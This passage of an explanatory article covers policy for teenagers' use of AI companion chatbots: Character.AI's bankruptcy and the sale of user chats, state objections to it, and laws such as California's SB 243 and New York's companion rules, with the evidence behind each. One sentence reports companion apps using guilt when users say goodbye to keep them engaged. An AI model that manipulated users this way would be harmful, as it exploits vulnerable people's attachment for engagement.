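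Teenagers' Reddit posts about Character.AI's outages and updates suggest that ending access abruptly can hurt. A company that bars minors could announce a date in advance, gradually shorten sessions and help users find someone else to talk to. It could also compare gradual and sudden endings to provide some of the missing evidence.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company can also lose control of what its users have confided. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if it couldn't find a suitable buyer. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' chats. According to Giella, the proposed sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors.

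The records include conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that they also include Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged. The states said the proposed deal did not limit what the buyer could do with the data.

On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform. Adults' accounts and chat histories would transfer to the new owner, but those of under-18s would not. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

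Excluding minors' accounts does protect teenagers, but probably not those who registered as adults. The ban on open-ended chat may not last. The Illinois Attorney General warns in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that Character.AI's restrictions on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them.

### What the laws require

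Several governments now require some of these safeguards. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI, filter some content and have a protocol for users who mention self-harm, according to a summary by Hopelab, a youth mental health organisation. Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law on AI companions also requires a crisis protocol and a reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human.

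Another law that Hopelab describes requires hourly reminders for minors and bans manipulative ways of keeping users engaged. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to protect children from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. A proposed US law, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors. California's governor vetoed a narrower restriction, AB 1064, over concerns that it could also block beneficial tools.

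Of these duties, crisis protocols have the most evidence, but that evidence is indirect. A company may be able to satisfy the law just by displaying a hotline, but the Koko trial tested more than that.

The timed reminders have much less support. No trial has shown that a reminder every hour or every three hours reduces attachment, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot for 40 minutes each night might never see one. The ban on manipulation has better support, because companion apps that use guilt when people say goodbye keep them online longer. Researchers still need to test whether removing these tactics leaves teenagers better off.

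Starting in July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots make. This count could mislead, because a chatbot that shows a hotline to everyone who asks about ADHD will make more referrals than one that shows it only to people in danger. It would be more useful to know how many people who needed a referral received one, and how many then contacted someone.
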